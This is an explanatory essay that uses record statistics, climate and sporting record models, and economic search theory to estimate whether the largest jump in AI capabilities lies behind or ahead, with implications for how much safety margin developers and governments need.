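# When to expect the largest jump in AI capabilities

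## What counts as a jump, and the answer if timing carries no information

AI capabilities advance in steps of different sizes. A developer releases a system that beats the best earlier score on some test, and the new score stands for a few weeks or months until another system beats it. Someone with a complete list of these steps, from the earliest AI programs to the last system people ever build, could find the largest and see whether it came early or late. Forecasters would like to know before the list is complete. The same question arises about release decisions. Each developer of a new system must decide whether, when and to whom to offer it, and one of those decisions will have greater consequences than any other.

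If the largest step has already happened, a laboratory or government can base its safeguards on experience, since whatever coped with the worst surprise so far should cope with the next one. If the largest step lies ahead, it needs a safety margin beyond anything it has seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. A large late step would make the dilemma worse, because the evidence collected before it would concern much weaker systems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a paper on the use of AI agents in science, describes the trend in capability as "steady rather than sudden, so institutions can plan for it". But a trend that is steady on average can still include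 large steps. A best score that rises twelve points every year may do so in twelve steps of one point or in a single step of twelve, which would give institutions far less time to react.

Record statistics, a small branch of probability, studies when new maxima occur in a sequence and how large they are. It has an exact answer for the simplest case, in which a step's place in the sequence carries no information about its size. AI progress probably doesn't fit this case, but it is the right place to start because any claim that the largest step comes early or late is a claim about how AI progress differs from it.

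### Levels, jumps and departures from trend

A *record level* is a score higher than every earlier score in its series. A *jump* is the rise in the best score when a new system beats the previous best. A *record jump* is larger than every earlier jump. A *discontinuity* is a jump far larger than the earlier trend predicted.

These can easily differ. If one new system appears each year and the best scores in successive years are 10, 13, 15, 25, 36, 48 and 61, the jumps are 3, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 13 points.

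The highest level, 61, comes last because each score in a list of successive best scores is higher than the one before. "The most capable system will come late" is therefore almost true by definition, and it is not evidence that the largest jump will come late.

The largest jump in this example, 13 points, is also the last, but it didn't have to be. If the final system had scored 55, the largest jump would have been the previous one, from 36 to 48.

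The largest departure from trend is a different jump again, the one from 15 to 25. Scores had been rising by 2.5 points a year, so it was four years of progress in one year. The final jump was larger, at 13 points, but scores were by then rising by 11 points a year, so it was only 1.2 years of progress. Someone who asks when the big jump happened could reasonably mean either one.

The *Discontinuous progress investigation* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures jumps in historical technologies in years of progress at the earlier rate. This unit makes ships comparable with software, but the result depends on how the earlier trend is modeled. For the steamship *Great Eastern*, AI Impacts found a discontinuity of around 400 years assuming exponential progress, but 11 or 13 years assuming a hyperbolic curve. What looks like a single leap is also often just the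 start of a new growth rate, as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* illustrates with the Pyramid of Djoser. Similarly, the 10-point jump in the invented series broke the old trend, and every later jump was larger.

The baseline is about the largest jump, which we can define using only a capability scale and a rule for what counts as the next system, without assuming a trend.

### The baseline

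K. N. Chandler founded the theory of records in *The Distribution and Frequency of Record Values* (1952). Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978), the standard introduction, derives the main results with hardly any calculus. Wergen's *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) reviews later work by physicists and statisticians. Most of this literature deals with records among raw measurements such as rainfall or race times. Here we apply the theory to the jumps rather than the best scores, because every best score is a record by construction.

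The assumption needed here is *exchangeability*. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) defines random quantities as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. If the sizes of the jumps are exchangeable, any shuffled order of them was exactly as probable beforehand as the order in which they occurred.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Kuchibhotla gives the example of quantities that each combine a private random part with a random part common to all. Suppose a new capability index adds the same unknown amount to every jump. The jumps are then correlated, since one large jump suggests that the others are large too, but they remain exchangeable because no position is favoured. Exchangeability does require every jump to have the same distribution. A trend in the size of jumps breaks it, and so does growing effort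 if it makes later jumps larger.

If *n* jumps are exchangeable and no two are the same size, all *n*! possible orders of their sizes are equally probable. The largest jump occupies any given position in (*n* − 1)! of those orders, so it has probability 1/*n* of being in each position, from first to last.

- The next jump, number *n* + 1, is a record jump with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Wergen calls this the stick-shuffling argument: put *n* + 1 sticks in random order and ask how often the last one is the longest.
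- If *m* more jumps are still to come, the chance that the largest of all *n* + *m* lies ahead is *m*/(*n* + *m*), because *m* of the equally likely positions are in the future. Glick derives the complement, the chance that a further batch of observations contains no new maximum.
- The expected number of record jumps among the first *n* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. One adds up the chance of a record at each position, counting the first jump as a record by convention.

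The last sum, the harmonic sum, grows very slowly. In Glick's table it is 2.93 for 10 observations, 5.19 for 100, 7.49 for 1,000 and 14.39 for a million, and Glick remarks that even mathematicians guess far too high. The sum also predicts well where order plausibly carries no information. For 65 years of Vancouver's monthly rainfall, it predicts 4.76 records per series. Glick counted record highs and lows, reading the years forwards and then backwards, and the average was 4.77.

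None of these results depends on the shape of the distribution of jump sizes. The probabilities are the same whether jumps cluster tightly around an average or include rare, enormous ones, because the formulas depend only on how the jumps rank by size. A distribution with rare, enormous jumps makes the largest jump much larger, but no more likely to come late.

### Seventeen jumps

A useful example is *n* = 17, the number of times the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose between the models GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The index is a single capability scale that the research organisation Epoch AI fits to models' results on many benchmarks, but only the number of rises matters for now.

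The chance that the eighteenth jump is the largest yet is 1/18, or a little under 6%. The expected number of record jumps among the first 17 is 3.4. Glick's variance formula, which sums 1/*i* − 1/*i*² over the positions *i*, gives a standard deviation of about 1.4, so two or five record jumps would not be unusual. The invented series earlier had five record jumps out of six. Random ordering produces five or more in only 16 of the 720 possible orders, about 2%, so a series like that would be a good reason to look for a trend.

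The chance that the largest jump is still ahead depends on how many remain. With *n* = 17, the formula *m*/(*n* + *m*) gives:

| Jumps still to come | Chance that the largest lies ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 17 | 50% |
| 51 | 75% |
| 153 | 90% |

So we can't say whether to expect the largest jump early or late until we specify how much of the sequence is left. Two forecasters could agree completely about the process that generates jumps and still disagree about whether the largest is behind us, because one of them expects progress to stall within a year or two. I suspect much of the intuitive disagreement is about when AI development will end, or when it will stop mattering which system is best.

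Nobody knows *m*, and putting a single best guess into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to 3 and to 51 further jumps. The chance that the largest jump lies ahead is 15% with 3 further jumps and 75% with 51, which averages to 45%. The average number of further jumps is 27, and putting 27 into the formula gives 61%. The results differ because the formula flattens out as *m* grows, so going from 27 jumps to 51 raises the chance by less than going from 27 to 3 lowers it.

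The chance that the present record survives *k* more jumps is 17/(17 + *k*). It falls to one half at *k* = 17, but then declines so slowly that the average wait for a new record is infinite, a result that Glick credits to Chandler. Yet the next jump is more likely to break the record than any particular later jump. Wergen notes that records at different positions are independent events when the observations are independent and identically distributed, so neither a recent run of records nor a long gap without one changes the chance that the next jump sets a record.

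But knowing the sizes of the jumps can improve the estimate. Suppose jumps on some test are equally likely to have any size from 0 to 10 points, and the largest so far is 9.9. The chance that the next one is larger is 1%, however many jumps there have been. 1/18 is right for someone who knows how many jumps there have been but nothing about how large they could get.

### Counting releases and counting years

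The analysis so far measures time in jumps, but people who prepare for AI measure it in years. The two measures are equivalent only if jumps arrive at a constant rate.

Suppose there is one jump in the first year, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the following years, for a total of 31. If the jumps are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the largest. The final year has 16 of them, so it has a 52% chance of containing the largest, compared with 10% for the first two years together. The largest jump will probably come late because there are more jumps in later years, not because individual jumps get larger.

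Medford and Vaupel (2019), in *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, give the general rule, building on a model that M. C. Yang published in 1975. The chance that a year brings a new record is the number of observations that year divided by the total number so far, including that year's. If the number of observations per year grows exponentially, this chance settles at a constant. Medford and Vaupel applied the rule to people who lived to at least 110, whose numbers grew by 6.8% a year, and found a long-run chance of 6.3% a year that somebody sets a new record for age at death. The model predicted about 8 such records by the end of 2014, and there were actually 10. If the number of AI jumps doubled every year, the chance of a record jump in a given year would settle at one half. Record jumps would then keep coming at the same pace per year, even as a shrinking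 share of releases produced them.

However, faster releases may also divide progress into smaller gains. A developer that releases a model every quarter instead of every year can turn one gain of twelve points into four gains of three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models on a common capability scale, suggests that the gain from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people felt that it was smaller. One explanation the paper offers for that impression is that a larger number of notable models, including o3, came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If those models set record levels along the way, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 counts as several jumps under the definition used here.

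If this is what happens when releases speed up, jumps per release shrink over time and are no longer exchangeable, while gains per year might still be exchangeable. The lean towards later years in the example of 31 jumps would then weaken or disappear. Yearly counting has its own distortion, because one dramatic product and a string of modest ones in the same year can look identical. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) measured progress in electronic components by calendar year and found that 77.8% of episodes of substantial advance lasted a single observed year. Neither unit is the correct one, but a forecaster ought to choose before looking at the data.

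A faster trend is ambiguous for the same reason. Epoch AI reports that the frontier score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Either larger jumps or more frequent jumps of the old size would produce that acceleration, but only larger jumps would count against exchangeability.

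### Record statistics and AI so far

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) applied record statistics to 385 AI tasks and 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, and to eight datasets from other fields. Yin and Wang took the attempts at each task in order and noted which ones set a new record level. If the attempts were exchangeable, the number of records would grow like the harmonic sum, roughly as the logarithm of the number of attempts. In all nine datasets it grew faster than that, though more slowly than in proportion to the attempts. Records also came in bursts, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the wait for the next tended to be. The order of attempts therefore carries information about when records occur. The study did not examine where the largest jump falls, and its result does not settle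 that question, because records can be frequent while each improves very little on the last.

The closest work on the size of jumps is an older paper, *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023), which collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, with data up to November 2021. Erdil and Sevilla measured each improvement in log-odds, a scale on which halving a small error rate counts about the same whatever the starting rate, and fitted a curve relating an improvement's size to its place in the sequence. The typical tenth improvement was about a quarter the size of the first. Improvements varied widely around the curve, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large ones are rare but cannot be ruled out.

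If errors are independent and normal, their fitted exponent of −0.57 and residual variance of 1.16 give the tenth improvement on a benchmark about a 19% chance of exceeding the first, compared with 50% under exchangeability. The largest jump on those benchmarks therefore tended to come early. It is doubtful how far this carries over to a broad capability index, because a single benchmark has a ceiling and researchers move on to a harder one as they approach it. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a slight clustering of large relative improvements around 2018 and 2019, and suggested that language models may have been improving quickly then while benchmark scores still had room to rise.

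As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used record statistics to estimate where the largest jump falls in a series of AI capability jumps, or how likely it is that the largest is still to come.

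## Temperature and sporting records: how a trend moves the largest value later

The largest jump in capability tends to come late only if jumps grow or arrive more often over time. A steady rise in capability doesn't by itself make the jumps non-exchangeable. Temperatures on a given date drift upwards over the years, and athletes may be improving too, so climate researchers and sports statisticians have studied the same problem with far more data than is available for AI. Below, one temperature reading or athletic performance corresponds to the size of one jump.

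### A drifting average

Ballerini and Resnick introduced the *linear drift model* in the 1980s to describe sporting records. The value at step *k* is

*X*ₖ = *Y*ₖ + *ck*

where *Y*ₖ is noise, independent at each step and always from the same distribution, and *c* is a constant drift. With *c* = 0 this is the exchangeable baseline. With a positive *c*, the last value has a head start of *c* over the one before it, 2*c* over the one before that, and so on.

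There is no general formula for the chance that the last value is the largest. For small drifts, Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, add up the head starts to get an approximation. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the chance that value number *n* is the largest so far is about

1/*n* + 0.48 × (*c*/σ) × √ln(*n*²/8π)

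The first term is the baseline and the second is the effect of the drift. The constant 0.48 is 2√π/*e*². The approximation requires at least seven values and a total drift *nc* well below σ. Only the ratio *c*/σ matters, so a slow trend in data with little noise can have the same effect as a fast trend in noisy data.

The same method gives the chance for every other position. To first order it rises in a straight line from the first position to the last, and a position exactly in the middle keeps its 1/*n*. (The published formula has a small slip, which makes the probabilities add up to more than one. Adding up the head starts correctly gives the straight line.)

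*Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate* (Wergen and Krug, 2010) tested the model on daily maximum temperatures, treating each calendar day at each weather station as its own series with one reading a year. At 187 European stations from 1976 to 2005, temperatures rose by 0.047 °C a year and varied around the trend with a standard deviation of 3.4 °C, so *c*/σ was 0.014. For the thirtieth year, the formula gives a 4.6% chance of a record high on any given day, compared with 3.3% in a stable climate. That is about 17 record highs per station in 2005 instead of 12, or around 40% more.

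The counts matched the model. An average series had 4.24 hot records and 3.66 cold ones over the thirty years, compared with 3.98 of each in a stable climate. Because nearby stations and neighbouring days share the same weather, Wergen and Krug estimate that the roughly 68,000 series were equivalent to only 400 to 500 independent ones. The effect is still clear, but it is moderate, since most of the hot records of 2005 would have occurred without any warming.

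Regional differences illustrate the importance of *c*/σ. Southern France and the North Sea region had especially many hot records for central Europe between 1957 and 2000, the first because it was warming unusually fast and the second because its temperatures varied unusually little from year to year. American stations showed a weaker effect than European ones because the country was warming more slowly and its temperatures vary more. The American readings were also in whole degrees Fahrenheit, which produces ties. Allowing for ties lowers the expected number of records in a stable climate from 3.98 to 3.75. The observed number was 3.86, so someone who ignored the rounding would have concluded that there were fewer hot records than expected in a stable climate, when there were actually more.

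Averaging reduces noise, which makes a trend easier to detect. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (Wergen, Hense and Krug, 2012) used monthly averages from 1,217 American stations. These averages had a standard deviation of 1.9 °C, compared with about 5 °C for daily readings. Between 2000 and 2010 there were 1.52 times as many hot records as in a stable climate and 0.48 times as many cold ones. The model predicted 1.44 and 0.50. By the same reasoning, an index that averages many AI benchmarks should reveal a trend in the size of jumps sooner than any single benchmark.

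The model did badly where the drift wasn't constant. At 43 European stations with data from 1906 to 2005, the average warming over the century implied 40% more hot records in 2005 than in a stable climate, but there were about twice as many. Most of the warming had come in the last few decades. Fitting a constant drift to an accelerating trend therefore underestimates the chance that the largest value comes at the end. More recent work uses richer models. *Joint space-time modelling for upper daily maximum and minimum temperature record-breaking* (2025), a study of stations in Spain, accounts for long-term trends, persistence and regional differences together.

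The model was also better at predicting when records occur than how extreme they are. In European data from 1980 to 2010, summer heat records were more extreme than summer cold records, as the model predicts. In winter, however, cold records were more extreme, because winter temperatures are skewed towards extreme cold. So a laboratory could correctly forecast that the largest AI jump will come late and still not know how large a safety margin it needs.

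### Why the type of noise matters

The shape of the noise distribution affects when the largest value occurs only when there is drift. If the noise has a hard upper limit, the best value after many attempts lies very close to that limit, and a slight upward shift can put many new values above the previous best. If the noise occasionally produces enormous values, the best so far is probably far above the rest, and the same shift barely raises the chance of beating it.

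The formulas of Franke and colleagues show how strong this effect is. From the 10th value to the 100th, the amount that a very small drift adds to the chance of a record grows tenfold for uniform noise, which has a hard limit. It roughly doubles for normal noise, stays the same for exponential noise, and drops by about half for a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*³. If the tail is so heavy that the noise has no finite average, the drift eventually makes no difference. So if the sizes of AI jumps are heavy-tailed, evidence that they are growing is a weaker reason to expect the largest one late.

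Drift can also make the chance of a record depend on whether the previous value was one. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, compared the chance of two records in a row with the chance if the two were independent. They found that a record is less likely just after another record if the noise is uniform or normal, but more likely if the noise is heavy-tailed. For a power-law tail with exponent 2 and a drift of 0.05 per step, a record was about three times as likely as usual if the previous value had also been a record.

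Wergen says the reason for these correlations is unclear. A plausible partial explanation is that one enormous early value can block new records for a long time while the drift catches up. A new record is then evidence that no such value remains in the way, so others may follow. With bounded noise, no value can be so far ahead, and a new record mostly makes the next one harder to set. Wergen also describes a practical test, which shuffles a set of measurements, adds an artificial drift, and checks whether the records cluster. If they do, the measurements probably have a heavy tail. The test can work with fewer than 64 measurements, and most series of AI jumps are about that short or shorter.

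### More competitors

Sporting records can become more frequent even if nobody improves, because more people compete. Yang's 1975 model, the source of the rule that Medford and Vaupel applied to human lifespans, isolates this effect. If period *k* has *a*ₖ exchangeable attempts, the best of all falls in period *k* with probability

*a*ₖ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)

Suppose the number of attempts triples every period, from 1 to 3, 9 and 27. The fourth period has 27 of the 40 attempts, so it has a 67.5% chance of containing the best one. With more periods, the latest period's chance approaches two thirds.

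Growth in athletics was much slower than that. Krug's *Records in a changing world* reports Yang's estimate that the relevant population grew by a factor of about 1.08 between successive Olympic Games. With this factor, the formula gives a 9.4% chance of a record at the twentieth Games, compared with 5% for a constant population, and a long-run chance of 7.4%. Athletes broke Olympic records far more often than this, and Yang concluded that population growth alone could not explain the rate. This led Ballerini and Resnick to the linear drift model, in which the athletes themselves improve.

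Later studies suggest that chance explains more record-breaking than one might think. Daniel Gembris and colleagues used results from 22 track and field events at the German championships between 1980 and 1989 to predict the following decade's records, assuming that only chance was at work. The predictions fitted 18 of the 22 events, all except the 110-metre hurdles, the pole vault and two racewalks, according to Scientific American's *Chance—Not Improved Skills—Explains Recent Record-Breaking in Sports*. For world records, *Statistics of records* found true improvement in 20–50% of disciplines.

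I don't think this overturns Yang's conclusion. Yang looked at the whole history of the Olympics, and comparing two successive decades can easily miss a slow improvement. The number of attempts is also hard to know, since leaderboards keep only the best performances. AI has a similar problem, because developers do not publish most of their unsuccessful training runs.

Where athletes did improve, they often did so suddenly. Wergen notes that record times in several long-distance events fell drastically after athletes began blood doping with erythropoietin, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. In the throwing events, athletes set almost no records once laboratories could detect anabolic drugs in urine. A constant drift describes neither case well. The date of the largest improvement depended on when a particular drug came into use. An AI series in which one new training method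 produced most of the gain would be just as hard to extrapolate.

### An exact formula for drift

For one type of noise, the linear drift model has an exact solution, and it turns out to be Yang's formula again. The Gumbel distribution approximates the largest of many independent values whose tails are normal or exponential. The chance that Gumbel noise is at most *y* is exp(−*e*^(−*y*/β)), where β sets the scale of the noise. With drift, the chance that value number *k* is at most *x* is

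exp(−*e*^(−(*x* − *ck*)/β)) = exp(−*e*^(*ck*/β) × *e*^(−*x*/β))

Now consider the best of *a* independent values without drift. All of them must be at most *x*, so we multiply the individual chance by itself *a* times, which gives exp(−*a* × *e*^(−*x*/β)). This is the same expression with *a* in place of *e*^(*ck*/β). A single drifted value at step *k* therefore behaves exactly like the best of *e*^(*ck*/β) attempts without drift. Yang's formula then gives

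P(largest at *k*) = *e*^(*ck*/β) / (*e*^(*c*/β) + *e*^(2*c*/β) + … + *e*^(*nc*/β))

and direct integration confirms it when *e*^(*ck*/β) isn't a whole number. Tripling the attempts every period has the same effect as a drift of about 1.1β per period. With Gumbel noise, the best result of each period cannot reveal whether attempts are getting better or just more numerous.

Suppose there are 20 jumps and *c*/β is 0.1. Summing the formula over the last five positions gives

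(*e*² − *e*^1.5) / (*e*² − 1) = 0.455

compared with 0.25 without drift. The first five jumps contain the largest with probability 0.10. The last jump alone has an 11% chance and the first has 1.6%.

A drift of this size is hard to detect. Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of 1.28β, so the drift is 0.078 standard deviations per jump. If we fit a straight line to 20 jumps, the standard error of its slope is about 0.039 standard deviations, half the size of the drift. A conventional significance test would miss the drift in roughly half of such series. A trend can therefore go undetected even when it nearly doubles the chance that the last quarter contains the largest jump.

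The effect on forecasts is even greater. The table below uses the formula to calculate the chance that the largest jump is still to come after 17 past jumps. Gumbel noise can be negative but jumps are always positive, so we apply the formula to the logarithms of the jumps, which rank in the same order. The drift is then a constant percentage change in the typical size of the jumps.

| Jumps still to come | Shrinking (*c*/β = −0.1) | No drift | Growing (*c*/β = 0.1) |
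|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 5 | 8% | 23% | 44% |
| 17 | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| 51 | 18% | 75% | over 99% |
| 153 | 18% | 90% | over 99% |

Without drift, the chance that the largest jump is still ahead depends entirely on how many jumps are left. If jumps are shrinking at this rate, that chance never exceeds 18%, even with infinitely many more to come. If they are growing, a few dozen more jumps make it close to certain. Two forecasters who both expect a long future for AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree slightly about the drift, and 17 jumps may not be enough to show which of them is right. The table assumes that the drift stays constant, but European temperatures did not drift at a constant rate over the last century.

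### Changing spread

A change in spread can also make the largest value likely to come earlier or later, even if the average stays the same. Suppose 20 jumps have normal noise and a constant average, but the last ten have half the standard deviation of the first ten. Numerical integration gives a chance of about 11% that the largest is among the last ten, compared with 50% if the spread hadn't changed. If the spread doubles halfway through instead, the chance is about 89%. Extreme values come mostly from the periods when values vary most. A forecaster who looks only for a trend in the average will miss this effect.

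With a hard limit, the effect can be far stronger. Suppose the first jump is equally likely to be any size between 0 and 1, the second between 0 and 1/2, the third between 0 and 1/3, and so on. A formula in Krug gives the tenth jump a 0.004% chance of being the largest so far, compared with 10% if the sizes had no trend. The average jump size falls here along with the spread, as it probably does on a single AI benchmark. If the maximum score is 100 and the best system already scores 90, no later jump can be larger than 10 points.

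A growing spread makes late records more common, by an amount that depends on the tail. For spreads that grow as a power of time, Krug found that with heavy tails the number of records still grows like the logarithm of the number of values, but with a larger multiplier. With normal or exponential tails it grows like the square of the logarithm, and with bounded noise it grows faster still. Wergen and Krug point out that a drifting average eventually matters more than such growth in the spread. With normal noise, a constant drift keeps the chance of a new record above some fixed level, while under a growing spread the chance still falls towards zero, though more slowly than 1/*n*.

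### When large jumps follow large jumps

The drift and spread models assume that the noise at each step is independent. This is reasonable for temperatures on the same date in successive years, because Wergen and Krug measured their average correlation at about 0.01. It is less obviously true of AI, where a laboratory that finds a productive new method may get several large jumps from it before exhausting it.

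The extreme case is a random walk, in which the size of each jump is the size of the previous one plus an independent random change, equally likely to be up or down. Wergen gives the chance that such a walk never rises above its starting point in *n* steps as

*q*(*n*) = (2*n*)! / (*n*!² × 4ⁿ)

A walk has its largest value at step *k* when it is below that value at every earlier and later step. The condition on the earlier steps is the same as the condition on the later ones with time reversed. The two parts of the walk are independent, so a walk of *n* steps has its largest value at step *k* with probability *q*(*k*) × *q*(*n* − *k*).

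For 20 jumps (19 steps), this gives a 33% chance that the largest is among the last five and a 33% chance that it is among the first five. The middle ten share the remaining 34%, compared with 50% if the jumps were exchangeable. Persistence without any trend makes both "early" and "late" more likely because a random walk tends to wander away from where it started. If it wanders down, the largest value is near the beginning, and if it wanders up, it is near the end.

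Records also cluster strongly. Immediately after a record, the next value has a one-half chance of being another record, however long the sequence has been. Wergen's review describes a test on the share prices of 366 companies in the S&P 500 index. A random walk with a small upward drift slightly overestimated the numbers of record highs and record lows, but correctly predicted the difference between them.

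In a short series, persistence is easy to mistake for drift. Suppose the last few AI jumps have been larger than the earlier ones. If the cause is a drift, later jumps should on average be larger still. If jump sizes follow a random walk, the next jump is equally likely to be larger or smaller than the last, and sizes may soon fall again. In both cases, the next jump is more likely to set a record than the baseline of 1/(*n* + 1) suggests. But only a drift would be a reason to expect the largest jump to be still far ahead.

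## Research as repeated search: when successive advances grow or shrink

The models of temperature and sport assume a trend in the values, whereas a family of economic models derives a trend in the size of jumps. In these models, researchers try ideas of varying quality at random, and the technology in use is the best idea anyone has tried so far. Most attempts fall short of the existing technology and so produce no jump. Whether successive jumps grow or shrink depends on how common very good ideas are (the upper tail of the distribution of quality).

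### Muth's learning curve

Manufacturing costs tend to fall by a constant percentage, typically 20%, each time cumulative output doubles, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained this pattern as the result of random search within a fixed population of possible methods. A factory tries new methods and keeps one only if it is cheaper.

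*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) sets out the simplest model of repeated search, in which the cost of each new method is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, a new method is cheaper with probability *c*, and the cheaper ones have an average cost of *c*/2. Each success therefore halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. The expected cost after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + *t*).

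That is too fast, since costs would fall by about half with every doubling instead of the typical 20%. To match that 20%, very cheap methods must be rarer, with the share of methods that cost less than *c* proportional to *c*³ when *c* is near zero. McNerney and colleagues get the same rate from a product with interacting parts, where each attempt changes three costs at once and succeeds only if their sum falls. Muth's theory also accounts for features of real learning curves such as a slow start, irregular improvements and an eventual halt.

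The same model describes a capability score with a maximum, if we read cost as the distance to that maximum. With uniform draws, each jump covers some share of the remaining distance, and every share is equally likely. On average, the first jump covers 1/2 of the starting distance, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. From any starting point, the next jump has a 62% chance of being larger than every jump after it. (The exact value is the Golomb–Dickman constant.) The jump after that has a 25% chance of being the largest, and all later jumps together have a 13% chance, however long the search continues. In the version with *c*³, the next jump's chance of being the largest falls to about 39%.

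### Tails without a ceiling

Now suppose that quality has no maximum, and that the chance of an idea exceeding *x* is *e*^(−*x*/*s*), an exponential tail with scale *s*. If the record is *r* and a new idea beats it, the chance that it does so by more than *y* is

*e*^(−(*r* + *y*)/*s*) / *e*^(−*r*/*s*) = *e*^(−*y*/*s*)

The size of a jump does not depend on the record *r*, so every jump has the same distribution and is independent of the earlier ones, as in the exchangeable baseline.

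With a Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding *x* is *x*^(−β), where β is the tail index. Here the old record's level doesn't affect the ratio of the new record to the old one, which exceeds *y* with probability *y*^(−β). For β = 2, the average ratio is 2, but the median is only 1.41 because a few enormous improvements pull up the average. Since each factor multiplies a higher level than the last, absolute jumps tend to grow. After a long run of records, the newest jump has a 48% chance of being the largest so far, and this chance doesn't fall as the number of jumps increases.

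The three cases differ less than they appear to. As Wergen explains, a change of scale can turn exponential values into values from any other continuous distribution. Muth's jumps are therefore exchangeable if we measure the logarithm of cost, and Pareto jumps are exchangeable if we measure the logarithm of quality. Measuring output per dollar instead of cost even turns Muth's shrinking jumps into growing ones. If cost is uniform between 0 and 1, output per dollar has a Pareto tail with index 1, so the same series of inventions tends to produce its largest saving per item early and its largest rise in output per dollar late.

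The machine-learning benchmarks that Erdil and Sevilla studied allow a rough check of Muth's model. Near the maximum score, their log-odds scale is almost the same as the logarithm of the error rate. Muth's model implies that jumps on this scale have no trend in size, but the typical tenth improvement was about a quarter the size of the first. So jumps on those benchmarks shrank even faster than they would in a search with a fixed ceiling. One possible reason is that the true ceiling was below 100%, for example because some test answers were wrong.

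### From attempts to years

Attempt number *n* sets a record, and so produces a jump, with probability 1/*n*, whatever the tail of the distribution. The expected number of jumps between attempt *n* and attempt 2*n* is about ln 2, or 0.69. A laboratory that makes 100 attempts a year can expect 0.69 jumps in its second year, 0.69 over the next two years, and 0.69 over the four years after that. If its cumulative attempts double every year, it can expect 0.69 jumps every year.

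The table below applies this to a search of 1,000 attempts. The last two columns give shares of the expected total gain after the first attempt, calculated from the average best value at each point.

| Distribution of quality | Chance that the next jump is larger than the last | Share of gain from attempts 2–10 | Share of gain from attempts 501–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a ceiling | 31% | 82% | 0.2% |
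| Exponential tail | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Pareto tail, index 2 | 61% | 7% | 30% |

If researchers make 1,000 attempts at a constant rate, the first ten take up 1% of the period and the last 500 take up half of it. If cumulative attempts instead grow exponentially from 1 to 1,000, the first ten take up a third of the period and the last 500 take up the final tenth.

Growth in effort makes the most difference for the exponential tail. At constant effort, 30% of the gain comes in the first 1% of the period, so in hindsight progress would seem concentrated early, even though no jump was more likely than any other to be the largest. With exponentially growing effort, the gain is spread almost evenly over the years. For uniform draws, the largest jump tends to come early in either case, but with growing effort "early" can mean the first third of the period.

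With a Pareto tail and growing effort, 30% of the gain comes in the final tenth of the period. With constant effort, the whole second half contributes only 30%, because jumps become rarer faster than they become larger. A heavy tail makes later jumps larger, but progress won't accelerate unless researchers also make enough attempts to find them.

### Two explanations of steady growth

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses a search model to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In the model, each idea applies to a random product, and an inventor gets a patent if the idea is better than every earlier one for that product. Each patent therefore sets a new record, and the rate of patenting settles at a constant when research grows exponentially.

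That result holds for any continuous distribution of quality, but the result for productivity doesn't. A constant flow of patents produces constant percentage growth only if the average patent is always the same percentage improvement. Kortum proves in the working paper *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) that this happens only when the distribution has a Pareto tail.

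The tail's index matters as well as its type. In Kortum's model, the average logarithmic improvement per patent is 1/β, where β is the index. Econometric estimates of this average are generally below 0.1, which implies an index above 10. With an index of exactly 10, the newest jump has a long-run chance of about 19% of being the largest so far, compared with 48% for an index of 2. Kortum's model therefore only moderately favours a late largest jump. The model also fits the data only partly, since with parameters in line with the econometric estimates, industrial research explains only 10–20% of observed productivity growth.

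*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) showed that steady growth doesn't require a Pareto tail. It treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. Twenty ingredients make about a million possible combinations, and thirty make about a billion. If the number of ingredients researchers have evaluated grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so fast that the quality of the best one grows exponentially, even with an exponential or normal tail.

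Growth in Kortum's model requires only a constant flow of successful ideas, because each idea is a percentage improvement. Growth in Jones's model requires an increasing flow, because the typical improvement becomes a smaller and smaller percentage. Kortum had emphasised that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, out of 390,000 including those granted to foreign inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this rise would imply an eightfold increase in the rate of economic growth, which hasn't happened. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. However, a separate count of breakthrough patents, identified by how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, also grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

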